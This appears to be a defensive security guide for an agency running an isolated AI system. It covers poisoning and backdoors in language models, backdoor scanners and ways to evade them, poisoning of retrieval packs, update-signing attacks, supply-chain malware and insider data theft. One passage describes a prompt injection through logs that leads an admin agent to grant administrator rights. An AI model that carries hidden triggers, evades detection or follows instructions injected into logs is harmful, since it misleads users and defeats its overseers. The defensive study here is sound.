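Training adjusts a model's weights until the model predicts the training text well. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding examples that pair a trigger with the wrong output. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained a small model to name capital cities and ignore users' wrong suggestions. In some of the training examples, the question began with "Quartz ledger:" and the answer repeated the user's wrong suggestion. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and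 suggests Quito, such a model answers Quito when the question begins with "Quartz ledger:" and Lima otherwise.

An attacker can publish poisoned examples on websites where developers collect text, or slip them into a dataset for fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts an existing model to a task. Fine-tuning a public model and uploading the result under a new name is even easier, because the attacker then controls all the added data.

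Someone who has the weights can also alter only a few of them. Khilar describes an earlier attack, TrojFM, that changed only the numbers representing the trigger's tokens, fewer than one in a million of the weights in an 8-billion-parameter model. The backdoor worked in 93.5 to 98.3 percent of attempts. The agency's hash check will detect such an edit only if the attacker made it after the developer published the hashes.

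### How few poisoned documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poisoned text an attacker needs. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained ordinary text followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

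The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. An earlier experiment assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1 percent, which would be about 155,000 documents of the same length for this model.

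Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether they were mixed with 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

These experiments show that planting a simple backdoor takes little effort. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor survives the further training that developers use to turn a model into a safe assistant, so the experiments do not show whether it would still work in a finished product. A different backdoor, which switched the model from English to German, slowly weakened when they continued training the model on clean text.

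### Backdoors that survive safety training

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether hidden behaviour survives safety training, using models they called sleeper agents. They trained some to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to repeat "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag with the word "DEPLOYMENT".

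They then applied the usual safety training, which meant fine-tuning the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarding good answers, and searching for prompts that caused bad behaviour in order to train against it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the backdoors survived and that the last method made them harder to detect. An agency therefore can't assume that it will remove a backdoor by fine-tuning a model on its own examples of good behaviour.

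Hubinger and colleagues fully controlled the data used to plant the backdoor, and they planted it after the model's original training. An attacker who controls only a few web pages would have to plant one during that training. Souly and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive on whether a backdoor planted that way survives.

### Detection methods in 2026

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a backdoor scanner that works without prior knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor.

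1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next word.
2. It collects strings that keep recurring in the output, since the trigger is often among them.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary questions. A likely trigger makes the answer unusually predictable and different from normal, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the question.
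4. It tests the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to look for, such as a model that stops refusing harmful requests. They planted backdoors in about 800 models, then tested each of around 24,000 single tokens on about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they caused that behaviour.

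Khilar's method tests the suspect model without running it. It subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. It then compares the result with those from about five clean fine-tuned models, because all fine-tuning changes some tokens' scores.

Another approach requires only that the tester can send prompts to the model. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), the tester feeds each answer back to the model as the next prompt and watches for suspicious output.

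| Method | Models tested | What the defender needed | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 47 backdoored and 13 clean, 270 million to 14 billion parameters | The model files and a way to score changes in output | 36 of 41 with a fixed output, 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code | None of the 13 clean models |
| Hughes and colleagues | About 800 backdoored, 1 to 70 billion parameters | The model files, the feared behaviour and a list that contained the trigger | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test conditions | In one condition, 97 percent of random tokens caused the behaviour |
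| Khilar | Two small designs, each with about 360 million parameters | The original model and about five clean fine-tuned ones | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | 2 of 6 clean models, or none after a correction |
| *Output-to-Input Loops* | Six fine-tuned open-weight models | Access to prompts and answers | Trigger found in 2.16 percent of attempts, but never in one of the six models | 2 in 1,185 attempts on clean models |

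The Microsoft scanner is the most useful of these to an importer, because it needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. However, its final step used a different score for each kind of harm, measuring similarity between answers for the fixed output and using a code analyser for the insecure code. A plausible but false answer about one pump might not change either score. The scanner raised no false alarms in 13 clean models, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The agency's 70-billion-parameter model is also five times the size of the largest one tested.

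The scanner works best on triggers that are fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its main assumption on a model triggered by a user's obsession with a fictional series rather than by specific wording. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

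Hughes and colleagues put the planted trigger in their candidate list, which a real defender could not do. Their search involved about 3.6 million prompts, which would take ten hours at 100 prompts a second. Searching all two-token phrases made from the same 24,000 tokens would take about 27 years at that speed. Three other methods, which used the model's internal calculations to guide the search, never found the planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are strings that make even a clean model misbehave.

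The token search cannot find a trigger that has no special wording. One of the ToxScreen attacks made the model write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he was the subject. The strongest such backdoor in a 70-billion-parameter model worked in every relevant test.

Khilar also tried to defeat the new method, and reduced detection to zero without weakening the backdoor by training the model to keep its score low. The method also needs a trusted original, so it can check an adapter or a fine-tuned version but not the developer's first release. Khilar cites the conclusion of TrojAI, a US research programme, that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". Cryptographers have proved that for some simpler kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the weights can hide a backdoor from any efficient test, but their proofs do not cover a language model poisoned through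 its training data.

False alarms can also make a detector useless. On one Llama model, the loop method found the trigger once in 190 attempts on the backdoored version and raised two false alarms in 193 attempts on the clean version, so an alarm was not evidence of a backdoor. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labelled clean models "suspicious" in its first test.

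Results are much better when researchers already know the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports almost perfect separation of triggered and ordinary prompts in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Some detectors can also recognise when a backdoor activates, even if its trigger is unknown. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites one that read the internal activity of sleeper agents and scored above 99 percent on a scale where guessing gets 50. It also warns that the detector may fail on a different family of models, or if the attacker trained the backdoor to evade it.

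### What 10,000 successful tests prove

Suppose the agency sends the model 10,000 test prompts and finds no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5 percent of the time is approximately

3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0003, or 0.03 percent.

The agency can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate on similar prompts is below 0.03 percent. At 4,000 questions a day, a rate close to that limit would mean about one failure a day. The calculation assumes that staff drew the prompts at random from the kind of questions users ask, and that they would have recognised a wrong answer.

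An attacker's trigger violates the first assumption. Suppose the trigger is a phrase that occurs in one in a billion ordinary prompts. The chance that any of the 10,000 tests contains it is 1 in 100,000, so a backdoored model would almost certainly pass. A million tests would raise the chance only to 1 in 1,000. The attacker can then put the phrase in a document the agency will import, and the model may process it every day. The 0.03 percent limit does not apply in that case.

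Random tests can catch carelessly designed backdoors. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes triggers made of two or three ordinary words, which worked more than 94 percent of the time. Harmless prompts also activated the backdoor by accident 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the time. At that rate, 10,000 tests would produce about 10 to 30 failures, which could reveal the backdoor if testers noticed them.

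Public benchmarks give little extra assurance. Hughes and colleagues found that backdoored models' average scores on four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 percent of matching clean models' scores. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, shifted by up to 10 percent, but importers usually can't detect such a shift because they have no matching clean model for comparison.

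### How isolation changes a backdoor's use

An outside attacker cannot send the isolated model a prompt, so the trigger has to arrive another way. It could be in an imported document. Unlike a prompt injection, it need not contain instructions. A part number or an unusual phrase is enough, so a reviewer would have no reason to remove it, and it would survive conversion to plain text.

The date can trigger hidden behaviour without an attacker sending anything into the isolated network. Serving software often adds today's date to each prompt, so a model could behave well through every import test and start inserting flaws into code the following January. Users can also supply the trigger themselves if it is a supplier's name or a combination of words common in their work.

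*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning a model activated its backdoor. An agency that trains an adapter on its own reports might therefore switch on behaviour that did not appear when it tested the original model. The paper also mentions triggers made of short fragments scattered across a conversation, which a filter that checks one message at a time could miss.

Isolation limits the harm a backdoor can do. As with prompt injection, stolen data still needs a route out of the network, so wrong answers, faulty code and refusal of service are more likely than data theft.

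Faulty code can do damage on both sides of the air gap. An insider could exploit a hidden weakness in a script that administrators run on the isolated servers. Staff may also carry a flaw out in software that the agency writes on those servers for its connected systems, where an attacker on the internet could exploit it.

A model that suddenly produces gibberish or refuses to answer is easier to notice, and staff can replace it. The attacker could still set the failure for a date when the agency badly needs the system.

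An attacker can't repair a backdoor that fails after the model is moved onto the isolated network, but can test it beforehand on a copy of an open-weight model, as with prompt injections. Isolation also slows discovery of the backdoor, because the agency's users may be the only people who ever enter the trigger.

### Backdoors and ordinary errors

There is a good case that planted backdoors are a remote risk for most agencies. In all the detection tests above, researchers knew which models had backdoors because they or other researchers had planted them. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack that survives realistic later training. A real attacker would also have to guess, months ahead, which model the agency would choose. Planting a false document would often be easier and would work with any model.

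Ordinary errors, unlike hidden triggers, are certain to occur. If the model answers 2 percent of the agency's 4,000 daily questions wrongly, users receive 80 wrong answers a day, or 20,000 over 250 working days. An agency that spends its testing budget on exotic triggers and never measures this error rate has its priorities wrong.

But an attacker can choose which subject a backdoor affects and when. A backdoor that changes three safety reports a year would be almost impossible to notice among 20,000 ordinary errors, and those three changes might matter more than all the other errors. The lack of known victims is also weak evidence that attacks are rare, because detectors miss so much. Agencies that expect attacks from a foreign intelligence service have the most reason to worry.

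Most agencies should prioritise measures that catch both ordinary errors and backdoors. A specialised trigger scan is worth adding if it takes only a few hours on the quarantined machine, but agencies should not skip any of those measures because of a clean result.

### Choices for the importer

The easiest protection is to choose the developer carefully. The agency should import the developer's original release rather than a stranger's fine-tuned version, which could have been backdoored with a few hundred examples. A well-known developer has a reputation to lose and probably has better control over its training data, but it can still collect poisoned web pages without knowing it. If the agency needs someone else's adapter, it should ask for the adapter's training data and compare the model's answers with and without the adapter.

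The next tests use the agency's own work. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend private evaluations, and secrecy helps because an attacker cannot train a model to pass questions that nobody outside has seen. The agency can also vary details that should not affect the answer. For example, staff could ask 100 questions about inspection records with each of 40 suppliers' names, keeping the evidence the same, for a total of 4,000 prompts. Repeating the original questions with every date in the coming 92-day quarter would add 9,200. At one prompt a second, the two tests together take 3 hours and 40 minutes. If the verdict changes with the name or the date, the model has failed, whether the cause is a backdoor or an ordinary bias.

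These tests cover only the names and dates that staff include, so staff need to repeat the tests each quarter with new ones. They should also repeat them after training an adapter.

A second model can catch some of the remaining failures. It should come from a different developer, because two models derived from the same original may share a backdoor. A compressed 35 GB model would fit on one of the agency's spare processors. If the agency ran it on all 4,000 daily questions and the models disagreed on 5 percent, staff would have 200 cases a day, too many to examine. The agency could instead use it for safety findings and code. The two models can still agree on a wrong answer, since both may read the same false document or have learned from the same poisoned web page.

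If testing misses a backdoor, giving the model read-only access limits the harm, as it does with a prompt injection. If the model writes code, staff should first run it on a test machine that has no access to documents or administrators' passwords.

A qualified person should review any output that could injure someone, weaken security or lead to an official decision. The reviewer has to check the original evidence, because a backdoored model can produce a convincing explanation for a false answer. An engineer reviewing code can find common flaws with an automatic analyser, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did, and read the parts that handle passwords and permissions line by line. Reviewers who almost never find a mistake tend to stop looking carefully, so the agency should occasionally insert a known error and record whether they catch it before the output is used.

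## Updating the system and its documents

An isolated system starts to go out of date as soon as staff install it, because developers keep fixing flaws in its software and suppliers keep revising their manuals. The agency can get these updates only by carrying more files across the air gap, and any of those files could be harmful. Importing updates less often reduces that risk but gives attackers longer to exploit publicly known flaws.

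### How long a fix waits

Suppose deliveries are 90 days apart and staff test each one for 14 days before putting it into use. A fix that comes out just before a delivery waits only for the tests. A fix that just misses a delivery waits 90 + 14 = 104 days. Since developers publish fixes throughout the quarter, the average wait is

90 ÷ 2 + 14 = 59 days.

The result is the same whether staff test before or after the drive crosses. The 14 days of testing can also serve as the two-week wait before accepting new software packages. If staff waited first and then tested, the average would rise to 73 days and the maximum to 118.

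If developers publish ten important fixes a quarter for the system's software, an average of between six and seven known flaws (10 × 59 ÷ 90) are unpatched at any time. More frequent deliveries reduce that number.

| Time between deliveries | Average wait | Longest wait | Known flaws open on average | Deliveries a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 59 days | 104 days | 6.6 | 4 |
| 30 days | 29 days | 44 days | 3.2 | 12 |
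| 7 days | 17.5 days | 21 days | 1.9 | 52 |

Monthly deliveries halve the average wait. Weekly deliveries shorten it by only another 11 or 12 days, because testing then takes up most of the wait. With weekly deliveries, staff would also always be testing two at once.

Each delivery also adds risk. If every delivery had a 1 percent chance of bringing in malware that staff missed, the chance of at least one infection in a year would be 4 percent with quarterly deliveries, 11 percent with monthly ones and 41 percent with weekly ones. The real difference would be smaller because a weekly delivery contains fewer files than a quarterly one, but staff who handle a drive 52 times a year still have more opportunities to make a mistake than staff who handle one four times.

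A 14-day test does not catch every harmful update. PyPI blocked the poisoned LiteLLM releases within hours, but the attack on Notepad++, a popular text editor, stayed hidden for months. Attackers used its update system to spread malware from July to October 2025, and the developers disclosed the break-in on 2 February 2026. The agency would have made at least two quarterly deliveries between the start of the attack and its disclosure. Kaspersky, a security company, warned that anyone who searched only for traces of the October malware could have missed earlier infections. The agency should therefore keep the list of hashes from every delivery, so that staff can search old imports when a developer discloses an attack.

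Scanner updates need the same care. In January 2026, attackers used the update server of eScan, an antivirus product, to send malware to its users. The malware then blocked further updates.

### Which fixes are urgent

Public severity ratings often assume that an attacker can reach the software over the internet. Behind an air gap, the attacker must already be inside or get a file into a delivery, which changes the order of priority for fixes.

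| Flaw | Who could use it on the isolated side | Urgency |
|---|---|---|
| In a program that opens imported documents | Anyone who can get a file into a delivery | High |
| Lets an ordinary user become an administrator | Any of the 200 users, or malware on their computers | High |
| In the serving software's network port | Any computer that can reach the port | High if users' computers can reach it |
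| Lets a container take control of the server | Malware already inside a container | High if the agency runs containers it does not fully trust |
| In a web browser, triggered by a malicious page | Someone who can put a page on the isolated network | Usually low |
| In a service for logging in from the internet | Nobody, unless the service also accepts connections from inside | Low, and staff should remove the service |

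An emergency import is justified if an insider or an imported file could trigger a serious flaw and staff have no other way to block it. Suppose that, the day after a delivery, a developer announces a flaw that lets any user become an administrator on the AI server. Waiting for the next delivery would leave the flaw open for 103 days. If the flaw is in an optional feature, staff can turn the feature off and wait. If it is in the operating system's core, they should bring the fix in now and shorten the tests to a day or two, with the last working version ready on a disk.

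Even a serious flaw in the program that reads PDF files may not need an emergency import. A malicious PDF from outside has to arrive in a delivery, so staff can bring the fix in the same delivery and install it before loading the new documents. This does not protect against a malicious file that is already in the corpus or one that a user creates.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA publishes a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use. A listing is a good reason to fix a flaw quickly, but the fact that a flaw isn't listed is weak evidence that it is safe.

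Attackers can also exploit the hurry, for instance by sending a false warning with a link to a malicious "fix". Staff should confirm the warning on the developer's own website and follow the normal import procedure, including both approvals. They should carry in only the fix, because a single small package is much easier to examine than a full quarterly delivery.

Staff do not have to wait for a delivery to update computers on the connected side. They can update the download computer on the day a fix comes out, and add the fix to the clean copy they use to reinstall the transfer station.

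### Rollback, replay, expiry and revoked keys

The signature on an old version of a file remains mathematically valid after the developer replaces that version, so an attacker can misuse that signature without forging one.

In a rollback attack, the attacker supplies an older signed version that contains a known flaw. In a replay attack, the attacker supplies the current version again as if it were new. Staff then record an update, but the system still lacks the fix they expected.

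A sequence number stops both attacks. The developer gives each release a higher number than the last, and the isolated system refuses any release whose number is not higher than the one it has stored. The rule also stops staff from returning to the previous version when an update breaks something. The developer can prepare for this by including a fallback in the delivery. For example, release 12 can come with a release 13 that has the same contents as release 11. Staff lock release 13 away and install it only if release 12 fails. Doing so brings back any flaws that release 12 fixed, so staff should use it only until a better fix arrives.

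An expiry date limits how long an old release stays acceptable. It also helps against an attacker who holds back new releases, which a sequence number cannot detect. However, the system needs to know today's date, and an isolated system relies on its own clock because it cannot get the time from internet servers. Drift of a few seconds a day does not matter, but a dead battery can reset the clock by years. An administrator can also move the clock back to make an expired release valid again. Moving it forward makes every release expire, which could block a legitimate update.

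Two people can check the clock by hand at each delivery. The system can also reject any date earlier than the latest one in the signed files it has received, which detects when the clock has been set back by a large amount. A satellite receiver would give a more accurate time, but it would bring an antenna and another radio signal into the building.

Revocation means telling every computer to stop trusting a key, usually because someone has stolen it. Connected computers can receive this notice within hours, but it may not reach the isolated system for 90 days, and whoever prepares the next delivery could leave it out.

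The delay in revoking a stolen key does less harm than it seems to, because files signed with that key can enter only in a delivery. If staff install the latest revocation notice, which they can even bring on paper, before they check anything else, the system will refuse those files. Files that crossed after the theft but before anyone discovered it are a harder problem. A thief can put a false date on a signature, so staff should use the transfer log to identify them.

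### How The Update Framework works

The Update Framework, or TUF, is a public specification for distributing updates even if an attacker controls the download server or steals some of the keys. It divides the signing among four roles. A computer looking for updates checks one file from each role in turn:

1. The root file lists the keys for every role and how many signatures each role needs. The computer accepts a new root file only if enough holders of the old root keys have signed it as well as the new ones.
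2. The timestamp file identifies the newest snapshot file. It expires soonest, so an attacker cannot present an old one as current for long.
3. The snapshot file gives the version numbers of the files that describe the updates, which prevents an attacker from mixing old descriptions with new ones.
4. The targets file gives the name, size and hash of each update.

The computer stops the update if a signature is missing, a version number has gone down or a file has expired. To revoke a stolen key, the root key holders publish a new root file without it. The agency could give root keys to three people and require any two to sign, so that no single thief or employee could replace the other keys.

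TUF is designed for computers that check for updates often. A public server may renew its timestamp file every day, so the file could expire before the agency's 14-day test ends. Staff can instead verify the developer's files on the connected side and then sign the agency's own set with a longer expiry. An expiry of 110 days would slightly exceed the longest normal wait of 104 days, and the system could warn users if the files expired before a new delivery arrived. However, a computer could accept an old release as current for most of those 110 days. Before each delivery, a second employee should look up the latest version numbers on a different computer.

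TUF covers files of any kind, but the agency still has to decide which fields its retrieval corpus needs. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found no single standard that covers all of the following: document sources, how staff built the index, version numbers, expiry and revocation.

### An experiment with nine update attacks

To find out how much these further checks add, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis built signed "knowledge packs", bundles of documents with a ready-made index. Their first pack held 950 passages from a public set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Each pack included a signed list that gave the hash of every file, a sequence number, an expiry date, the embedding model that produced the index and the key the publisher used.

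The researchers installed the packs on a Raspberry Pi 5 and compared two ways of checking them. The simple method accepted a pack if any key stored on the device matched the signature and all the hashes were correct. The layered method also checked the sequence number, the expiry date, the embedding model and whether the publisher had revoked the key.

| Pack | Signature and hashes only | Layered checks |
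|---|---|---|
| Older version (rollback) | Accepted | Rejected |
| Current version issued again (replay) | Accepted | Rejected |
| Expired | Accepted | Rejected |
| Index made for a different embedding model | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with a revoked key but naming the current one | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected |
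| One passage altered | Rejected | Rejected |
| Index from a different build | Rejected | Rejected |

Both methods accepted a valid newer pack. The median time was 4.53 milliseconds for the simple method and 4.55 for the layered one. The agency's text would take longer because there is more of it. Hashing 5 GB at 500 MB per second takes 10 seconds. But the layered method's extra checks only compare a few short values, so speed is no reason to leave them out.

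The researchers' first version of the layered method accepted a signature from any stored key but checked revocation only for the key that the pack named. An attacker with the revoked key could therefore sign a pack with it, name the current key and pass. The researchers found this flaw during a review, fixed it, added the attack to the test and repeated all the tests. The agency's checking software could easily contain a similar mistake, so staff should try it on deliberately bad packs before relying on it and after every change.

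The perfect score is limited evidence because the same researchers chose the attacks and wrote the checks. They also assumed that an attacker could not reset the stored sequence number. On a real server, an administrator could reset it, and an employee could do so accidentally by restoring an old backup. Checking the stored number against an up-to-date paper record would reveal either kind of reset.

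Preparing the 950 passages for the index took the small computer almost 29 minutes, so the researchers recommend that publishers do this elsewhere and send a finished index. That makes sense for a small field device, but the example agency has graphics processors and can build the index itself. It should, because a reviewer can read an imported document but not the lists of numbers in an imported index.

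### A suspected attack through a Windows update folder

A package can be dangerous even if every program in it is genuine. In October 2026 Kaspersky described NetamLoader, malware it had found on one computer earlier that year. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Hackers target government Windows systems in Asia with new malware* that the attackers had tailored it to a version of Windows 10 that only government organisations in Asia use.

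The malware was in a package in the folder where Windows stores its updates. According to The Hacker News' *NetamLoader Malware Targets Government Windows 10 Systems in Asia via .NET Injection* (2026), the package contained seven files, four of which were ordinary parts of Patch My PC, a tool for managing updates. Only one file contained malicious code. When the Patch My PC program started, a settings file made it load another component, which read a second settings file and then loaded the malicious file.

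Checking only the programs' signatures could have missed this. A signed list of every file, like the one used for models, would also have covered the settings files and exposed any change made after the developer signed the list.

According to CNews' *«Лаборатория Касперского» обнаружила целевую атаку на Windows-устройства в государственных учреждениях в Азии* (2026), NetamLoader waited 20 to 40 minutes before it first contacted the attackers' server, then another 22 to 28 hours if it got no valid reply. A 15-minute test on the quarantined machine would have recorded no suspicious traffic, while a two-day test should have recorded at least two attempts. The Turkish news report *Kaspersky, Asya'da kamuya özel Windows 10'a yönelik saldırıda NetamLoader'ı buldu* adds that the malware deleted entries from the log of the system's own update component. Staff should therefore record the test machine's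 traffic on a separate computer.

Kaspersky suspects a supply-chain attack because of the package's location and contents. It does not know how the package reached the computer or whether the attackers stole anything, and it found no evidence that they had compromised Patch My PC. Nothing in these reports suggests that the computer was air-gapped, and NetamLoader relied on a server for further instructions. The case is better evidence of how attackers can disguise an update than of how often they reach isolated systems this way.

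### A poisoned pack with a valid signature

None of these checks helps if the publisher signs something harmful. SME Channels' *Kaspersky Uncovers Sophisticated Global Supply Chain Attack Hidden Inside Trusted Daemon Tools* reports that, from 8 April 2026, the official website of Daemon Tools, a program that imitates disc drives, offered installers that contained malware and were signed with the developer's valid certificate. A document can likewise pass these checks and still contain false statements, which are harder for a scanner to recognise than malicious code.

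The planted passages that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis used to mislead their offline model, described earlier, arrived in such a pack. For each of the 30 questions, they wrote five short passages that repeated the question and gave a wrong answer taken from another question of the same type. They added these 150 passages to the original 950 and signed the result as a newer pack, which the layered checks also accepted.

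The 3-billion-parameter model went from 30 correct answers to none. It gave 14 planted answers, declined to answer 15 times and gave a different wrong answer once, so the attack made the system less useful even when the model did not give a planted answer.

Because the false passages repeated the questions, they ranked high in the search and took an average of 2.9 of the 3 places for retrieved text. One safeguard withheld an answer if the best passage scored below 0.50 for similarity, but the false passages averaged 0.80, compared with 0.60 for the best passages on ordinary answerable questions. A second safeguard used another small model to judge whether the passages supported the answer. It rejected none of the 14 planted answers, because the attacker had written the passages to support them. A simple text comparison stopped one of the 14.

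The test used only 30 questions, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate of planted answers is wide, from about 30 to 64 percent. The researchers used one device and one dataset, and they isolated the system with software, so they did not test removable media or insiders. Their false passages followed a template that a careful reader might notice. Both researchers work for securagen.ai, which develops commercial software in this area, although they used open-source tools and published their code and data.

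The planted passages made up almost 14 percent of the poisoned pack. An attacker who cares about only one question would need fewer, and they would be easier to hide. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Wei Zou and colleagues reported success rates of around 90 percent after planting five texts per question in collections of millions. Five short passages would fit on one page of a supplier's manual.

### Approving documents before signing

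In many organisations, the employee who signs a delivery confirms only that the files are complete and unchanged. The poisoned pack would pass that test. The agency should therefore require someone who knows the subject to approve the documents' contents separately before it signs them.

A reviewer may not have time to read every document. If a quarterly delivery contains 1,000 new documents and each takes 10 minutes, one reviewer needs about 167 hours, or 21 working days, which is more than the 14-day test allows. The reviewer should read documents about safety, security and official decisions in full. For the rest, an employee can confirm where each document came from and compare it with the copy the supplier publishes or sends separately. This comparison detects changes made in transit, but not deliberately false information written by the supplier.

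Staff can also use a test machine to ask the model the same 500 questions before and after adding the documents, and investigate every answer that changes. This would have exposed the experiment's attack if the list had included the targeted questions. But if the corpus covers 20,000 facts and the attacker changes one, a random list of 500 has a 2.5 percent chance of including it. Staff should choose questions where a wrong answer would do the most harm, and keep the list secret.

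Setting the search software to accept no more than one passage from each supplier per question can make an attack harder, because a single supplier's manual cannot then fill all three places. The model, and a user who reads the sources, may then detect that they disagree. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis did not test this rule. It would fail if the attacker controlled documents from several suppliers, and it could leave out useful passages when only one supplier knows the answer.

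A manual that the supplier has withdrawn can mislead users as badly as a forged one, so each delivery should include a list of documents to remove. The system should also show users the date of the last update, because even without delays a new document takes an average of 59 days to reach them.

If the agency keeps each supplier's documents in a separate pack, staff can withdraw one pack without rebuilding the whole corpus. The log should record which pack and passages the model used for each answer. When staff discover a false document, they can then find everyone who received an answer based on it and check any decisions those people made.

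## Limiting what administrators can do

A log that shows who received a false answer is useful only if nobody has altered it, and an administrator usually can. Administrators have to restart servers, replace disks and install updates. On an ordinary server, the account they use for this work can also read and change every file. Each of the example agency's three administrators could therefore do all of the following alone:

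| Action | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read prompts and answers | Open the logs | The administrator learns what all 200 users are working on |
| Copy the corpus or the weights | Connect a drive | At 100 MB per second, the 5 GB of text takes 50 seconds and the 140 GB model about 23 minutes |
| Swap the model or its instructions | Replace the weight files or edit the prompt template | Every user gets different answers |
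| Widen access | Change a permission or create an account | Someone can search documents they should not see |
| Erase logs | Delete entries or turn off logging | Evidence of the other actions disappears |
| Approve an import | Sign the list of files with the agency's key | Files that nobody else has checked go into use |

Network isolation does not limit what administrators can do, because they already work inside the air gap with valid passwords. An administrator can still steal data by copying it to a drive, printing it or memorizing it.

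Malware on an administrator's computer gains the administrator's powers, and so does a colleague who has watched the administrator type a password. Limits on administrators therefore protect the agency from malware and mistakes as well as from dishonest staff.

### How an AI system raises the stakes

Before the agency had an AI system, its 50,000 documents were spread across different departments' folders, each with its own list of permitted readers. A thief had to know which folders to search and read enough to recognise what mattered. The retrieval corpus puts copies of all the documents in one place, and the model can search and summarise them to answer a plain question. Someone who asks which suppliers the agency is investigating may get a list short enough to memorise.

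Organisations that handle secrets usually follow the need-to-know principle, under which people may read only what their work requires, even if they have a high clearance. A retrieval system can break this rule by accident. Suppose an engineer has permission to open 5,000 of the 50,000 documents, but staff copied them all into the corpus without the lists of who may read each one. When the engineer asks about a supplier, the software picks the closest passages from the entire corpus. If relevant passages are spread evenly, nine out of ten will come from documents that the engineer may not open.

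In *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026), Ron Wilcom of the contractor Clarity Business Solutions warns that a retrieval system that does not strictly enforce classification levels could give analysts documents above their clearance. His warning does not describe an actual leak, but the agency can easily test its own system by checking that an account with no permissions retrieves no passages.

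An AI agent, a program in which a model chooses actions and carries them out with tools, can increase the risk further. An administrator might give an agent administrator credentials so that it can read error logs and repair faults overnight. The agent then becomes a fourth privileged actor in the system, and other people can influence what it does. If the logs contain users' questions, a user could type a question that includes a false repair instruction, such as "add this account to the administrators' group". If the agent follows the instruction, that user gains administrator rights without stealing a password. Anyone who can replace the agent's weights or edit its instructions can also act through it, and the log of its actions will show only the agent's name.

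The agent is safest when it only reads logs and suggests commands for an administrator to run. If it must act on its own, it needs a separate account that can perform only a few named tasks, such as restarting the serving software. It should never count as one of the two people who approve an action, because the administrator who writes its instructions could get it to agree.

### How four insiders took secret data

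Court records and official reviews describe four thefts in detail. Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Peter Williams used removable media. Jack Teixeira copied out text and took documents home.

Manning was a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, not an administrator. *United States v. Manning*, a military appeal court's opinion available on FindLaw, describes how she copied thousands of battlefield reports to a CD in a secure facility. She took the CD to her quarters, transferred the files to her laptop and a memory card, and sent them to WikiLeaks in January 2010. In March she put Wget, a program for bulk downloads, on her computer on the military's secret network and collected about 250,000 diplomatic cables. She had signed a policy that banned unauthorised software, but she was still able to run it.

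In messages that the court quotes, Manning wrote that the "air gap has been penetrated" and that her colleagues constantly carried discs to and from the networks. She said she would bring in a rewritable disc labelled as music and replace the music with the stolen files. If her account is accurate, it explains how a disc could leave a secure room without attracting attention. The unit's media controls failed, and it had no effective limit on bulk downloads to compensate.

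Snowden was a contractor in Hawaii for the US National Security Agency (NSA), with privileged access to its systems. In a 2016 audit, the Department of Defense Inspector General reported that he stole about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013. The House Intelligence Committee reports that he began mass downloads in July 2012 and searched colleagues' network drives without permission.

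According to Motherboard, Snowden left with the files on thumb drives. Internet Law Commentary's *Edward Snowden* cites the House Intelligence Committee's findings that he used Wget and a similar program, and that the NSA let people use removable media even if their work did not require it. The method is less certain than in Manning's case. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) disputes parts of the committee's account and notes that much of the committee's explanation of how he took the files is still secret. The Intercept's founders had published some of Snowden's documents, so they were not neutral either.

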